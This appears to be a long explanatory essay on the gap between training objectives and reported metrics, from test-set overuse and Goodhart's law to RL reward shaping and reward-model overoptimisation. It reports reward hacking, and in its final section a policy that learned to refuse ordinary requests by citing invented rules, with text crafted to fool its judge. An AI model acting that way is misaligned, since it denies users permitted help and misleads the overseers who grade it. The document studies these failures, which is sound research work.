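Researchers had reused a few popular test sets for years, and many expected the published scores to be badly inflated. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this by building new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

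Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder, rather than because researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images. Such fitting should have made the newest models lose the most accuracy, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. The researchers could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by including only the easiest candidate images.

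*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* avoids this complication because it studies Kaggle competitions, which usually split one pool of examples at random into public and private test sets. It found that the accuracy of top entries typically differed by less than one percentage point between the two sets. Larger gaps mostly occurred where the test set was tiny or the split was not random.

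More recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately used the test set to choose hyperparameters. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language task. For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

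The inflation affected rankings more when only one model had an inflated score. When Fregonara and colleagues chose one model's settings on the test set and its rivals' on validation data, the model overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. When they chose every model's settings on the test set, only two changed rank, and those two had been nearly tied. They warn that a search that learns from earlier results could inflate scores more than their random search did.

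The formulas help explain why the damage is small. On a test set of 10,000 images, a model with 95 per cent accuracy has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so the top score among 100 equally good models would overstate accuracy by only about 0.55 points. Even that assumes the chance errors in their scores are independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracies alone would imply, and proves that this limits overfitting. If the chance errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large.

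Large test sets bring r close to 1. The studies that found little inflation changed only the data, and their results make another test set less valuable and a different function more valuable.

Hardt concludes from this history that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because rankings of models carry over well from one dataset to another and accuracies don't. He doubts that language models' rankings will be as stable, partly because the models are unequally prepared for the tests, which "train-before-test" is meant to correct. Many benchmarks also combine scores from different tasks, so adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

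He also sees a limit to how much it helps to correct a language-model judge with a small number of human labels. If the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### When the second grader is worse than the first

So far both graders have been equally good measures of quality. If the second grader's errors have a standard deviation of s₂ instead of s, its inflation becomes

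ρ·s·s₂·m/√(1 + s²)

Suppose the second grader's errors have a correlation of only 0.5 with the first grader's but are twice as large (ρ = 0.5, s = 1, s₂ = 2). Both graders then give the best of 100 checkpoints a score of 3.55, so the developer gains nothing by using separate graders.

The second grader may also respond too weakly to quality. If it registers only half of any real improvement and its errors are unrelated to the first grader's, it gives the winner 0.89 when the true value is 1.77. A developer who relied on it might reject a worthwhile change. In the summarising project, ROUGE came close to not responding to quality at all, and after training it could no longer tell good summaries from bad ones. Reporting a separate metric is harmful in such cases, because it is less informative than the score it replaced.

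Developers can estimate ρ only where they have a more reliable standard to compare the graders with, such as careful human judgements. Researchers have done this for automatic translation metrics, and have also found errors that language-model judges share. But they usually measure these correlations on ordinary outputs. Training can lead a system to produce outputs unlike any in that sample, and the two graders may agree more or less closely on them. Best-of-100 selection changes the outputs less, because it can only pick from what the system already produces.

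### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme, so very high scores usually reflect both good quality and an error that raised the score. This changes if a grader is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose a grader scores perfectly, except that one output in a hundred triggers a fault. The fault adds a bonus much larger than any difference in quality, and the bonuses vary so widely that the output with the largest one always scores highest. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 10 outputs, probably none is faulty, and the average quality of the chosen output is 1.39. With 100 outputs it falls to 0.92, and with 1,000 it is practically zero, because a faulty output almost always scores highest.

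A held-out grader without the fault would expose the false score at once, while one with the same fault would confirm it. A developer who tested both graders on 50 ordinary outputs would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no faults, and could believe that ρ was low even though the graders shared the fault that produced the false score.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

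Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same problem in RLHF. They write the reward as true quality plus an independent error, then select for higher and higher rewards. If the error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has much lighter tails, average quality returns to where it started, however high the reward, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

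The penalty in the summariser's reward, which discourages text unlike the original model's, doesn't solve the problem. The logarithm in that penalty, averaged over outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. Suppose the trained model gives an answer with a reward of a million once in every 100,000 answers. This adds 10 to the average reward while leaving nearly every answer unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward this way while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

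Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs. They prove that this limits how far the reward can rise when errors have tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ). The largest of n such errors grows like (log n)^(1/θ). As n goes from 100 to 10,000, the largest error grows by about half if errors are normal (θ = 2) and more than triples if θ = ½.

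It isn't clear whether current reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. Yet experiments with reward models find overoptimisation, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

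They give an example in which the grader is right on average at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The grader scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but for outputs within one standard deviation of the mean, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly every output that scores above 4 is therefore a mediocre one that the grader has overrated. However strict the selection, the average quality of the selected outputs never exceeds 1.

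Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when quality and error are both normal but have a covariance c. In the notation used here, each extra point of score brings, on average,

(1 + c)/(1 + s² + 2c)

extra points of quality. They concentrate on errors that vary less than quality does, in which case the result is always positive. But the formula also allows for larger errors. If s = 2 and the correlation between quality and error is −0.6, then c is −1.2 and each extra point of score lowers quality by about 0.08. This could happen if a chatbot's flattery raised its score by more than the accompanying loss of accuracy reduced it. The errors need not be heavy-tailed for selection to make the system worse. A second grader that flattery didn't affect would show the decline, while one with the same weakness could show an improvement.

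## Surveys and experiments on reinforcement learning practice

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long trained on one function and reported another, and this became common practice with Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment, which dates from 2013, lets a program play dozens of Atari 2600 games. The program sees the screen, chooses joystick moves and receives a reward whenever the score changes. Researchers usually report the average final score.

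### Why Atari agents trained on a different score

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play seven Atari games. Their method, DQN, is a form of Q-learning, which learns estimates, called Q-values, of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The team tested its agents on the unmodified games but used reward clipping during training, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever the size.

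Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards because Atari scores differ so much in scale. The highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Larger rewards produce larger adjustments to the network, so a learning rate that works for one game could be useless for another. Clipping let them use the same settings for every game, but they acknowledged that it could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

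The training objective also discounted later rewards. An agent that receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on learns to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and about 15 decisions a second, a point that arrives after 12 seconds counts for 0.16 of a point, and one that arrives after a minute counts for about 0.0001. The reported score counts both in full. Even so, agents generally get higher full scores when they train on discounted rewards, according to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. They point out that discounting discourages an agent from putting off scoring. As with the likelihood-based forecasts, a different training objective can do better on the reported metric than the metric itself.

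Reward clipping is harder to defend on those grounds. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but an agent trained on clipped rewards gets the same reward for a ghost as for a pellet. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) tried to train on the real rewards. With the clipping simply removed, the typical size of the adjustments to the network's weights varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could work for all of them. They therefore developed Pop-Art, a method that keeps rescaling the network's targets as it learns.

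With Pop-Art, the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level, but the clipped agent played more safely by shooting at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues say this was partly because the discount factor, which they had left at 0.99, made both agents short-sighted. Bringing one part of the training objective closer to the metric can therefore lower the score if another part still differs. Across 57 games, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32, and the median difference was close to zero.

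### What the separate score failed to catch

Researchers adopted clipping and discounting to make learning easier, not to make their reports more reliable. Reporting the raw score did prevent some misleading results, since an agent that collected many small rewards and missed the large ones would score badly. But researchers also used the raw score to choose checkpoints. They often tested the agent regularly during training and reported the result for its best version.

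Machado and colleagues objected to reporting the best of many checkpoints because it biases scores upward and hides unstable learning. A fresh test of the chosen checkpoint removes the bias but still hides the instability. In the game Centipede, an older algorithm called Sarsa reached a high score early and then collapsed, while DQN was more stable but peaked much lower. Reporting each algorithm's best checkpoint would leave out the collapse. Machado and colleagues proposed reporting the average score over the last 100 episodes (complete attempts at a game) before fixed points in training, such as 50 million and 200 million frames, so that nobody chooses a checkpoint.

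"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" also addresses a weakness that changing the scoring function would not have fixed. Atari games are deterministic, so the same moves from the start always produce the same result, and a program can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. The paper demonstrates this with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for good sequences and replays the best one. It then introduces "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the previous move with 25 per cent probability at each step.

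| Game | The Brute, normal game | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, normal game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

The Brute beat DQN at the normal versions of Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost badly at both, although the scoring function was the same. Changing the test conditions revealed that the Brute had been memorising, much as testing on new examples reveals that a classifier has memorised its training data.

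The raw score is also an imperfect measure of the intended goal. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards and ignoring what a human player would see as the point of the game. An agent trained on the raw score could learn to do this, and its reported score would look excellent.

Atari researchers still train agents on discounted return and report the undiscounted score. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) says this mismatch is "perhaps desirable" because the undiscounted score can act as a kind of test setting, but thinks it deserves more thought than it gets. A separate evaluation function also helps when comparing agents trained with different discount factors, since neither agent's objective is a neutral measure. Castro asks researchers to state the discount factors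 for both training and evaluation, and to use the same evaluation factor for every algorithm they compare.

Other differences in the training objective are easier to miss. By default, some popular software libraries end an episode when the player loses a life, while others wait until the game is over. Castro shows that this setting can greatly affect DQN's performance. He also finds that researchers now less often follow an early recommendation to tune algorithms on one set of games and report results on another. If they tune and report on the same games, the raw score they report is also their selection criterion.

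### Shaping rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Game scores give fairly frequent feedback, but in many tasks the true reward arrives only at the end. A robot that must reach a door may wander for a long time before it gets there by chance. Designers therefore add shaping rewards for apparent progress, and these can change which behaviour is best. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward for riding towards its goal and received no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

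Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives each situation a value, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For an agent that starts at s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

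[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels a negative term in the next bracket. If the potential is bounded, and is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy, or rule for choosing actions, by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that only shaping of this form guarantees this when the designer knows nothing about the environment.

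In Hansen and Dumitrescu's terms, the shaped reward and the true reward are coherent, because the same policy is optimal for both. Coherence does not determine how quickly an agent will find that policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial Q-values and on the size of the task's own rewards. Adding a constant c to the potential leaves the best policy unchanged but lowers each shaping reward by (1 − γ)c, which can help or hinder learning.

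The guarantee can also fail when researchers report results, because they often add up rewards without discounting. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. A robot that stands still 100 metres away receives −99 + 100 = 1 point of shaping reward per step, so its undiscounted total after 1,000 steps is 1,000. A robot that walks straight to the goal at one metre per step collects only about 150 points. The discounted shaping rewards total 100 points for both robots, so the learner would have no reason to stand still. But a researcher who reported the undiscounted shaped total could rank the stationary robot first.

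### Why a learner may need a different reward

Some researchers argue that a designer should sometimes train on a reward that differs from the true measure in ways the potential formula would not allow. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes the reward an agent learns from and the fitness its designer uses to judge it. It defines the optimal reward as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness in the environments it may face.

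They tested this idea in Hungry Thirsty, a simulated grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one unit of fitness for each time step it is not hungry. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and the agent can't eat while thirsty. Drinking relieves thirst, but on each later step thirst returns with probability 0.1. Drinking adds no fitness directly, but the agent must drink to keep eating.

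Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each with a value for every combination of hunger and thirst, and measured the fitness of a Q-learning agent over 75,000 steps. Many of these functions led to higher fitness than the best reward based only on fitness. The best one gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so the agent had an immediate reason to drink. Results were best when this difference was about 0.04. When the reward for avoiding thirst was too large, the agent drank more and ate less.

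With unlimited time, an agent trained on fitness alone would learn to drink too. The extra reward helps because real agents have limited time and abilities. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, develop this argument and claim that well-designed internal rewards can improve an agent's performance on the designer's own goals. The argument supports separate functions for training and reporting, since the designer still has to measure success by fitness. It also means a reward that works well for one agent may not suit another with different limitations.

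### What papers on driving reported

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that 13 used shaping rewards and two others were borderline. These rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake other vehicles or steer straight. These are often good habits, but a driver sometimes has to break them.

Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers closely, mostly by corresponding with their authors. Eight used shaping, but only two of those acknowledged it, and none explicitly separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. One of the two that acknowledged shaping reported that its cars took poor racing lines partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

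Knox and colleagues checked the reward functions by comparing the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine papers, and the crash had the higher return in seven.

They then worked out how much risk each reward function would accept. Suppose a parked car gets a return of 0, a completed 10-kilometre trip gets 10 and a crash halfway gets −90. If a share p of trips succeeds, driving and staying parked have equal value when

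10p − 90(1 − p) = 0

so p is 0.9. That means nine completed trips for every crash, or one crash every 95 kilometres. A car that crashed slightly less often would do better, according to this reward, than one that stayed parked. By the same method, none of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would accept 2,000 times as many crashes. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

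Only three of the eight papers with shaping reported the return. Most compared their trained cars by other metrics, so readers could not tell whether frequent crashes were due to the learning algorithm or the reward, just as they could not tell with the summariser's disappointing win rate. Researchers can find out by calculating the return for the car's actual drives and for similar drives without the crashes. If the safe drives have the higher return, the algorithm failed to find them. If the drives with crashes have the higher return, the reward is at fault, and more training could make the car worse.

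Knox and colleagues propose defining the training reward and the true reward separately, reporting the return under each, and using the true return as the main metric. Designers can still train on a different reward, but this approach requires a true reward that covers everything important, which existing driving metrics do not provide. Miles per disengagement, for example, covers only distance and how often the autonomous mode is switched off.

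A realistic penalty for crashing could stop the car from learning, because the car drives badly early in training and staying parked could score better than driving. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty at the start but training with a smaller one, then raising the training penalty to the true value as the car improves. The function used for training would then match the reported one by the end of training.

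### When designers tune the reward by trial and error

Knox and colleagues heard from researchers on eight of the driving papers, all of whom had designed their rewards by trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 22 of 24 reinforcement-learning experts had designed their latest reward the same way. A designer who does this has to judge each trained agent by some measure other than the reward. Even if that is always the true measure of the task, the designer chooses each new reward for its effect on a particular learning algorithm with particular settings.

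Booth and colleagues tested how well rewards tuned in this way carry over to other algorithms and settings. They used a version of Hungry Thirsty with 200-step episodes and again measured success by the number of steps without hunger. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They removed those that obviously encouraged the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each one, under several discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the reward functions by the measure of success.

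The rankings had little in common. Booth and colleagues compared them using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and about 0 when they agree on half. The correlation between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, meaning that the better of two reward functions at one setting was also better at the other in only about 54 per cent of pairs. Between two learning rates, the correlation was 0.11. With one reward function, agents spent roughly 94,000 of 400,000 training steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99.

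Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues tested 107 human-written reward functions with Q-learning and three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Five of the six correlations between algorithms were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth, between PPO and A2C, was 0.25. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the true measure, which gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. The case for a different training reward therefore depends on the learner, since Singh and colleagues' Q-learning agents needed a reward that encouraged drinking, while PPO and A2C did best without one.

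The most dramatic result also illustrates the optimizer's curse. One reward function averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN but only 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had picked it out for this large gap, then retested it with 30 new runs of each algorithm. The gap was smaller but still large, with DDQN averaging about 139,000 steps and A2C about 15,000.

### How experts designed rewards

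Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the same world. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and submit the best combination. They knew that their agents would be judged by the true measure and that the ten best would earn them a $10 bonus.

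All the available algorithms could learn from the true measure directly, but 97 per cent of participants added shaping. Of the 30 participants, 16 (53 per cent) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the world. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

One participant, for example, gave the agent 0.5 points for each step when it was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 point when it was neither. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that leaves the water has a 39 per cent (0.9⁹) chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again. The best policy under this reward is to stay by the water, hungry, and collect 0.5 points per step. A test with food and water close together would not reveal the problem.

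Booth and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to the way participants thought about rewards. Most (83 per cent) ranked the four states from worst to best and gave each a matching number. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up, which means an agent can collect a large total by staying in a mildly good state. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that people without AI expertise could specify rewards about as accurately as goals, although they much preferred goals. The tasks were simple and actions had predictable effects, so the finding doesn't contradict the earlier study, but it suggests that rewards are not unusually hard for people to use.

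The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They trained three standard algorithms on every reward each participant had tried. Fifteen of the 22 (68 per cent) had rejected a reward that, with at least one algorithm, did clearly better than the one they submitted. DDQN spent about 1,000 steps without hunger when trained on one participant's submitted reward, and 138,000 when trained on a reward the same participant had tried earlier.

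The 68 per cent figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Participants failed if a reward they had rejected beat their chosen one with just one of three algorithms, by 20,000 steps in a million, so they had several chances to fail. They also weren't told to find a reward that worked with other algorithms. The results for the 5,196 reward functions are stronger evidence that good rewards don't carry over, though they come from the same small environment.

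Both parts of the study show that when a designer uses a separate metric to tune the reward, the metric becomes a selection criterion and loses much of its independence. Luck is a minor part of the problem because participants tried only about four rewards each, and the top score among four equally good rewards overstates true performance by about one standard error on average. The larger risk is that the reward suits one algorithm and the designer credits the algorithm for the better results.

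Researchers often test whether a new component is useful by removing it and training again. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may fall simply because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. It would fall on held-out episodes too. It would be fairer to tune the reward separately for each version with equal effort, or to give both versions the same reward, tuned with neither. Booth and colleagues advise researchers to define the reward twice, once as a fixed part of the task, used to judge every algorithm, and once as a setting of the learning algorithm that can change with each one.

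### Training on success within k attempts

Language-model developers have recently begun to merge two functions they used to keep apart. When a model writes code or solves mathematics problems, a program can often check the answer, and the usual training objective is the expected reward for a single attempt. But developers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

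pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The number of attempts allowed per problem, k, can change which model scores higher. Suppose a test has two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, so it scores 50 per cent with either one attempt or eight. Another solves each problem on 40 per cent of its attempts, so on average it scores 40 per cent with one attempt and 98 per cent with eight. Training for single attempts favours the first model, although the second is far more useful to someone who can check eight answers.

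*RSPO* (2025) and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) are two of several methods that train on pass@k directly. The formula shows what changes. The benefit of a small increase in p is proportional to the slope

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

The slope is always 1 for single attempts. For eight attempts, it is 5.6 when p is 0.05 but only 0.06 when p is 0.5. Training on eight attempts therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and largely ignores those it already solves half the time. This helps with hard problems but does little to make the model reliable.

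Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach on Llama 3.1 70B. They trained the model to solve programming problems within eight attempts, then tested it on a different set of problems. The gains extended well beyond eight attempts, and with up to 100 attempts the solve rate improved by more than 10 per cent over the baseline. They used two learning algorithms, each with both an unbiased and a biased estimate of the pass@k gradient.

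| Learning algorithm and estimate | Easy problems, 1 attempt | Easy problems, 100 attempts | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm, unbiased | 29.6% | 48.9% | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| First algorithm, biased | 26.7% | 51.5% | 7.0% | 21.9% |
| Second algorithm, unbiased | 28.0% | 49.5% | 7.6% | 18.7% |
| Second algorithm, biased | 27.2% | 53.8% | 7.7% | 21.3% |

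The biased estimate gave better results with 100 attempts in every case, but it lowered the success rate for a single attempt in three of the four comparisons. A developer who reported only pass@100 would present this as an improvement, even though users who read only the first answer would usually get a slightly worse model. Castro's advice about discount factors applies here too. Developers should state which k they trained on and which they report, and include the result for one attempt if people will use the model that way.

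Training on pass@k makes most sense when users can reliably pick out a correct answer. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) describes pass@k as an approximation to choosing the best of k answers with a reliable reward model. If the checker is unreliable, more attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer will pass. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but one in a hundred of its wrong programs passes the tests anyway. The tests will wrongly count the problem as solved 1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63 per cent of the time with 100. Training on pass@100 with these tests rewards the model for such programs, and a report based on the same tests counts them as successes. It is reasonable to match the number of attempts to how people will use the model, but the developer still needs a different checker for the report.

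## Controlled experiments with a held-out reference grader

Stiennon and colleagues found overoptimisation in their summarisers by asking people to judge the summaries. Measuring it in detail this way requires many human comparisons for every point on a curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Other researchers have since adopted this design, which lets them track a training score and a held-out score through the same run. Some recent experiments also show how the held-out score can be misleading.

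### One grader for training, another for checking

The design has four steps:

1. A reference grader labels the data. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which scored pairs of answers to the same instruction. The answer with the higher score counted as the better one.
2. The researchers train a smaller grader on these labels. Gao and colleagues trained graders with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons.
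3. They optimise a language model, known as the policy, against the smaller grader. They do this either by reinforcement learning or by having the model write n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. Both graders score the results.

The smaller grader corresponds to the reward model in an ordinary RLHF project, and the reference grader corresponds to the people whose preferences the reward model should predict. The policy never trains on the reference grader's scores, but the smaller grader learned from them, so the two graders may share errors.

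### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They took the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one and defined

d = √KL

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.18 for the best of 10 answers and 2.43 for the best of 1,000. Two formulas fitted the reference grader's scores:

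best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average score from the reference grader minus the original policy's average, so it starts at zero. In the best-of-n formula, α is the gain per unit of d at the start, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. The coefficients have similar roles in the other formula, but its slope is infinite at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near that point.

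Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The reference score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers and reaches its maximum of 1.00 at about the best of 148. It falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The smaller grader's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who reported that score would see steady progress long after the reference score had started to fall.

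Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then tested its predictions by running the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula still fit. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the training score.

Normally distributed errors that were independent of quality could not have produced the peak, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other distribution or that some other process is involved. They suggest that ordinary noise, the source of the optimizer's curse, accounts for the difference between the slope of the training score and α.

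The experiments also tested several ways to delay the decline:

- Larger training graders led to higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the grader grew, so the improvement came through β.
- More comparisons helped, but graders of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.
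- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.
- A penalty on KL divergence, like the one in the summariser's reward, had the same effect on the reference score as stopping early. At any given distance, it raised the training score without raising the reference score, which widened the gap. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

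Distance from the starting policy is a poor way to compare the two optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues instead plotted the reference score against the training score, the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It replaces the reference score with win rates judged by GPT-4, and the reinforcement-learning formula fits them well. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so these data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the formula's logarithmic term is correct. The effect of the amount of preference data is also less settled. Gao and colleagues varied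 the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

### When the reference grader makes the same mistake

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with language-model judges. Their reference grader was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

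Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference grader's. Liu and colleagues trained policies from three language models against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, then tested them on 1,000 new prompts.

With the non-reasoning judges, the results resembled Gao and colleagues' curves. Most policies eventually got a 9 from the judge they had trained on, while their scores from the reference grader rose and then collapsed. This happened with judges of every size, though with larger ones the reference scores peaked higher and collapsed later. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest judge, and none prevented the collapse.

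Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored highly with both graders. Their reference scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues appeared to have found a way to avoid overoptimisation, judging by these scores alone.

Liu and colleagues then read the answers. One policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing invented rules and to add text that made the refusal look correct. All of the more than 100 answers they examined from this policy used the same strategy. The reference grader was already instructed to mark down answers written to win a high score. Liu and colleagues added instructions aimed at this strategy, but the grader still failed to detect it.

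The judges' agreement with the reference grader on ordinary answers poorly predicted these differences. In this table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference grader | Reference scores of its policies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with marking criteria from the reference grader | 89.7 | Low |
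| Reasoning, 8 billion, no imitation of the reference grader | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, with imitation | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, with imitation | 89.3 | High |

Policies trained against a judge with an agreement of 85.9 scored highly with the reference grader, while those trained against a judge with an agreement of 89.7 scored poorly. Imitation of the reference grader explained the difference between the two 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning matters. Another possible explanation is that imitation passed on the reference grader's weaknesses along with its strengths, so that an answer that fooled the judge would fool the reference grader too. The correlation ρ between the two graders' errors could then be moderate on ordinary answers and close to 1 on the answers the policy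 learned to give in training.

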